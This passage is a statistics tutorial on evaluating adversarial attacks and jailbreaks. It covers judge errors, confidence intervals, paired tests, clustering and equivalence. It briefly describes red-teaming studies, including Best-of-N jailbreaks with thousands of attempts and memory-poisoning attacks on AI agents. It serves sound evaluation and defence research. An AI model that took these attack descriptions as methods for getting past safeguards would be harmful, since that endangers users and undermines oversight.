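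A lenient judge inflates the ASR most for attacks that make many attempts. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each harmless reply as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ = 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this calculation and shows that real successes accumulate in the same way, so the difference between one attack's ASR after a single attempt and another's after 400 mostly reflects the number of attempts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack called Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. On one small model, it had the highest reported ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the fraction of its judged successes that people confirmed.

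That correction has weaknesses. To save effort, people labelled only replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of replies. Nobody counted the harmful replies that the first judge missed, so the correction can only lower a success rate, and it will overcorrect for attacks whose successes the judge tends to miss. It will also overcorrect for attacks with several positives per request, because only one of them needs to be real.

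A factorial experiment can deal with this by having people label a random sample of replies in every cell, including some that the judge called harmless. The sample gives estimates of t and f for each combination of attack and model, and the true rate is then

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the two invented models, the formula gives (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10% and (30.5 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 10%. If a judge does no better than guessing, t equals f, so the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

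## Confidence intervals for attack metrics

If an experimenter repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a repetition: attacking the same trained network on new images, restarting the attack from a new random point, training the network again, or moving to another dataset. The interval calculated from the same results depends on that choice.

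### What an interval covers

| What changes in a repetition | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|
| Test images | These trained networks differ on images like these |
| Random seed of the attack | The attack would give a similar score if run again |
| Training runs | These architectures or training methods differ |
| Datasets | The difference holds on average over similar datasets |

One table of results can support several confidence intervals. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to unlabelled images. It compares the method with the best of three alternatives on each of 11 datasets. When the test images covered every class, the average gain was 2.71 points, with a confidence interval from 1.55 to 3.88. This interval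 is calculated from 11 differences, one per dataset, so it describes the average gain over similar datasets. The same analysis would suit a comparison of defences, although this study isn't about attacks.

They also tested the individual images within each dataset and found a significant gain on all 11, including a gain of only 0.41 points on food photographs. The food result supports a claim about new food photographs, but not about datasets outside the 11. In the conditions with 1,000 sampled tasks per dataset, they also did not treat the 11,000 tasks as independent evidence about datasets.

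Predicting the gain on a single new dataset requires a third interval. The published interval implies that the gains have a standard deviation of about 1.74 points between datasets. If they are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval is 2.71 ± 2.23 × 1.74 × √(1 + 1/11), or about −1.3 to 6.8 points. The method is better on average, but it could still do slightly worse on the next dataset.

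### One success rate

Suppose an attack succeeds on 64 of 100 independent images. The normal approximation takes the observed rate p and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 54.6% to 73.4%. If the attack never succeeds, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 100 failures proved that the attack can't work.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible true rate would produce. It contains every rate π for which the observed p lies within 1.96 × √(π(1 − π)/n) of π. Solving for π, with z = 1.96, gives

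centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 64 of 100, the centre is 0.6592/1.0384 = 0.635 and the half-width is 0.0960/1.0384 = 0.092, so the interval is 54.2% to 72.7%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 64 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true rate at which 64 or fewer would have that probability.

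| Successes in 100 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.6% to 73.4% | 54.2% to 72.7% | 53.8% to 73.4% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are similar when the success rate is near 50% but differ when it is near 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 2%, an attack on 100 images has no successes 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), in which case the normal interval excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval excludes it about 5% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval about 1.5%. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for any true rate, so its interval is usually wider than necessary. Wilson's coverage averages close to 95% but can fall below that at particular rates.

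*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population and recommends reporting standard errors based on the normal approximation. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts the approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but argues that it usually makes error bars much too small on specialised tests with fewer than a few hundred.

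The objection is correct, but the count of the rarer outcome matters more than the number of questions. With 1,000 images and a true success rate of 0.2%, the attack again has no successes about 13% of the time, and the normal approximation fails just as it did with 100 images and a rate of 2%. Very robust models and very weak ones both produce low counts of the rarer outcome. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a single rate.

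A claim of safety needs only an upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR). If none of n attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 100 attempts, it is 3.0%.

### Two models on the same images

Suppose two trained networks face the same attack on the same 1,000 images and have robust accuracies of 52% and 50%.

| | Model 2 correct | Model 2 wrong |
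|---|---|---|
| Model 1 correct | 460 | 60 |
| Model 1 wrong | 40 | 440 |

The models agree on 900 images, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the 100 discordant ones, (60 − 40)/1,000 = 2 points. If b and c are the two discordant counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(100 − 0.4) / 1,000 = 1.00 point

The paired interval is therefore 0.04 to 3.96 points. The formula for two separate sets of images would give a standard error of 2.24 points and an interval from −2.4 to 6.4. The paired interval is less than half as wide because the image effect cancels. Computing it requires the individual outcomes, or at least the two discordant counts, which papers seldom publish.

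McNemar's test checks whether the discordant images favour one model more than chance would explain. If the models are equally robust, each discordant image is equally likely to favour either one. The simple version of the test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) = 400/100 = 4 with a chi-squared distribution and gives p = 0.046. The exact version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in 100 fair coin tosses, which is 0.057. The exact test is slightly conservative because the count can only take whole values. The evidence is borderline, and an experimenter who picks the version after seeing both p-values can report the difference as significant or not at the 5% level.

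Comparing the models' separate Wilson intervals would hide the difference, because the intervals, 48.9% to 55.1% and 46.9% to 53.1%, overlap heavily. Overlap is a poor test even when the models are tested on different images. Two intervals with equal standard errors stop overlapping only when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference is significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors.

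*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks computed on convolutional deepfake detectors and tested on a vision transformer, using 713 fake images. The paper's new attack succeeded on 44.3% of the images (Wilson interval 40.7% to 48.0%) and an earlier attack on 39.6% (36.1% to 43.2%). These intervals overlap, but only the new attack succeeded on 74 images, and only the earlier one succeeded on another 40. The paired interval for the difference is 1.9 to 7.7 percentage points, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.0019.

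On a second set of 693 higher-quality images, the success rates were 32.1% and 28.3%. Korgialas and colleagues ran no paired test on this set and, because each attack's separate interval was wide, claimed only that the ordering was consistent. If the two attacks disagreed on 16% of images, as before, a paired interval for the difference would run from about 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. That interval excludes zero, so they may have missed a real difference.

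The new attack also used three source models and the earlier one only two, which may explain part of its lead.

A paired interval over images leaves out the variation between training runs. Suppose Models 1 and 2 in the invented example are single runs of two architectures, and the standard deviation between runs, estimated from other experiments, is 0.5 points. The variance of the difference rises from 1.0 to 1.0 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the interval for the difference between the architectures becomes −0.4 to 4.4 points.

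### Clusters of related outcomes

The formulas so far assume independent outcomes. Attempts that use the same prompt, frames from one video and photographs of one person tend to succeed or fail together. Such a group is a cluster. The usual correction adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

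Suppose an attack is tried three times on each of four prompts, and it succeeds every time on two prompts and never on the other two. The success rate is 50%, and the deviations from it add up to 1.5 or −1.5 in each prompt's cluster of attempts. The clustered standard error is √(4 × 2.25)/12 = 0.25, the same as for four independent attempts. Treating the 12 attempts as independent would give 0.14.

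With m attempts per cluster and a correlation ρ between them, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 30% over 100 prompts with ten attempts each. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and the 1,000 attempts give the same precision as about 182 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller as finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. In this example, a threefold increase would require a correlation of about 0.9.

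A bootstrap can also be used when there is no simple formula for a metric's confidence interval. The experimenter draws whole clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recalculates the metric, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the percentile interval. Drawing individual attempts instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

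If the metric is an ASR over eligible inputs, each resample needs a new denominator as well as a new numerator. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents. A question was eligible only if the agent gave the expected answer both with no memory and with an unpoisoned one. The number of eligible questions was therefore a result of the experiment and differed between language models. The paper defines a separate measure for the share of eligible questions.

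The same benchmark's test items are also clustered, because all 1,891 come from only 235 generated scenarios, about eight per scenario. The items cover five kinds of attack and two answer formats, so a single attack in a single format has roughly one item per scenario. Clustering matters more when averaging over the five attacks, and the experimenter should then resample whole scenarios.

More outcomes per cluster can't make up for having few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this point to planning tests of language models. For instance, a thousand coding problems from ten software projects give only ten clusters for a claim about other projects. The ordinary cluster bootstrap is also unreliable with so few clusters.

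The bootstrap fails when there are no successes, because every resample has none either. For the 403 failed prompt-injection attacks on GPT-5.4, the Wilson interval is 0% to 0.9% if the attempts are independent. If attempts that share one of the 35 attacker goals always had the same outcome, the upper limit would be 9.9%. The right limit lies between these two, but we can't tell where from the outcomes alone.

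Repeated runs of an attack on one image form a cluster too. Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and counted an image as a success if at least two runs succeeded. This rightly kept the sample size at 713 instead of 2,139, but it changed the metric. If each run independently has a 30% chance of success on an image, the image is counted as a success 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. Averaging the three outcomes for each image would have kept the ordinary success rate and the correct sample size.

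Each crossed image pair or model pair belongs to two clusters, so confidence intervals require the variance formulas for crossed images or a method like a jackknife that leaves out whole detectors.

### The median smallest perturbation

An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation sometimes finds none within its limit. Leaving those images out makes robust models look weaker than they are. In this small example, the attack searches up to a size of 8:

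| | Smallest successful perturbations | Median without failures | Median with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 2, 3, 4, none, none | 3 | 4 |

Model 2 needs a larger perturbation at every rank, but dropping its two failures produces a tie. Counting each failure as a perturbation larger than 8 fixes this. If fewer than half of the attacks fail, the median doesn't depend on the exact values assigned to the failures, but calculating the mean requires a further assumption about those values.

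A confidence interval for the median perturbation can be computed from ranks. If the images are independent, the number of images whose perturbation is below the true median has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. With 100 images, the 40th and 61st smallest values form an interval with 96.5% coverage. If 30 attacks fail, both values are known. If 45 fail, the 61st value belongs to a failed attack, so only the interval's lower limit is known. If more than half fail, the experimenter can report only that the sample median exceeds the search limit.

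A median can miss a difference that affects a minority of images. *BruNet* (Wang, Motley and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that outline bruises in 86 photographs, scoring each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. One version of the BruNet program scored 0.129 higher on average than a rival, OneFormer. The median of the 86 paired differences was only 0.0125, and its bootstrap interval (−0.0055 to 0.0627) included zero, although the difference was significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.0044 after Holm's correction). Probably the two programs did about equally well on many photographs and OneFormer did much worse on some. Perturbation sizes can follow the same pattern, so it is best to report a median with the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget.

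### The area under the accuracy curve

The points on an accuracy curve are not independent, because they come from the same network and usually the same images. An experimenter therefore can't combine the separate intervals for each budget into an interval for the area under the curve. The simplest solution is to calculate one area per training run and treat the areas as ordinary scores. Bootstrapping over runs does this by resampling whole curves.

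Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. Suppose five runs have normalised areas of 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.64, and the usual t interval is 0.59 to 0.69. The percentile bootstrap gives about 0.61 to 0.67, which is about 63% as wide. Its variance estimate is 4/5 of the usual one, and it makes no allowance for estimating that variance from five numbers. With 20 runs, its interval is about 91% as wide as the t interval. Most robustness papers use three to five runs, and for these the t interval is the better choice.

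To generalize to new images as well, the experimenter can resample both runs and images at once, keeping each image's outcomes at all budgets together. This counts the residual noise more than once, as Clark's min F′ does, so the interval is a little too wide.

### The best of several attacks

Experimenters often try several attacks and report the highest attack success rate (ASR). This rate is too high on average, because picking the highest favors attacks whose measured rates were raised by chance. Suppose ten attacks all have a true ASR of 50% and the experimenter tests each on a separate set of 100 images. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the ten is 57.7% on average. An ordinary 95% interval around the highest rate lies entirely above the true rate in about 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% of experiments. Using the same images for every attack usually reduces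 the bias, since the measured rates then tend to rise and fall together. Choosing the attack on half of the images and measuring its ASR on the other half removes the bias.

The same bias helps a defender who trains several models and reports the most robust one. In Mohammad and colleagues' comparison, it tends to understate their own method's gain, because they picked the strongest alternative on each dataset from the same results they used to measure the gain. Against a single fixed alternative, the gain was 2.98 points instead of 2.71, though part of this difference arises because different alternatives really are best on different datasets.

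An image-by-image worst case counts an image as successfully attacked if any attack succeeds on it, so there is no need to pick the strongest attack. Each image then has one outcome, and the Wilson interval applies to the success rate of that exact set of attacks.

"Worst case" can also mean the lowest of several average scores. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten models from RobustBench under several measures of perturbation size and took each model's lowest robust accuracy. On average, it was 23.5 points below the accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 11.2 points below the average over all the measures. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 23.5 as the gap between the average and the worst case.) Worst-case accuracy computed image by image would be lower if attacks under different measures fooled the model on different images. For example, if two attacks each leave a model with 50% accuracy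 but fool it on opposite halves of the images, the lowest average is 50% and the image-by-image accuracy is zero.

### Showing that two models are equally robust

A non-significant test isn't enough to show that a difference is absent, for example that a defence needing less compute is as good as one needing more.

*An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (Rahnama and Tseng, 2021) uses attacks to find the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. The method relies on the attack behaving similarly on every image. To support this, Rahnama and Tseng compared the average pixel change across images with a one-way ANOVA and got p = 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and p = 0.94 for a sample of ImageNet. They took these values to show that the means were the same.

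Suppose an experiment tests three architectures with two runs each. Their mean robust accuracies are 50%, 52% and 54%, and the standard deviation between runs is 10 points. The ANOVA finds no significant difference (F = 0.08, p = 0.93), but the 95% interval for the difference between the first and last architectures runs from −28 to 36 points, so the experiment can't rule out a large difference in either direction.

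Rahnama and Tseng had far more data than this, and their estimates are more informative than their p-values. For CIFAR-10, the interval for the mean pixel change was 0.000018 to 0.000023, while the 85th percentile of the changes was about 0.018. The average change across the test set is tiny, but the interval doesn't measure how much the changes differ between images. The mean is also a weak measure of how an attack behaves, because increases and decreases in pixel values cancel out wherever they occur.

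To test equivalence, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference between two models that would not matter in practice. The experimenter concludes that the models are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

For the two networks with 52% and 50% robust accuracy, the 90% paired interval for the difference is 0.4 to 3.6 points. They are equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. Equivalence at 5 points holds even though the 95% interval excludes zero, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The margin largely determines the result, so the experimenter has to set it before seeing the data.

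Establishing equivalence can take many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and two architectures are truly equal, 80% power requires about eight runs per architecture for a margin of 3 points and about 69 for a margin of 1 point. Showing that several architectures are all equivalent requires every pairwise interval to lie within the margin.

Wang and colleagues call two versions of their bruise program comparable after a test found no significant difference (p = 0.41). Their interval for the median difference, −0.013 to 0.013, is better evidence of comparability because it would fall within an equivalence margin of 0.02. However, the mean scores differed by 0.029, so the versions might not meet the same margin on the mean.

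### What to report

An author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks for the sources of variation that error bars cover, the method behind them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. A robustness experiment needs somewhat more detail:

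- Units: the number of training runs, images, prompts and datasets, which of them the interval treats as random, and any clusters.
- Eligible images: the rule for including an image, the number that met it for each model, and whether all models shared one set.
- Attack settings: the attack and code library, the budget and its norm, the steps, restarts and seeds, and how the experimenter combined several attacks.
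- Interval method: for example "Wilson, 95%" or "percentile bootstrap over 235 scenarios, 10,000 resamples", with the discordant counts for any paired comparison.
- Family of comparisons: every comparison the experimenter made, the correction for multiple testing, and any equivalence margin set in advance. When *evalci* reanalysed a public ranking of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after such a correction.
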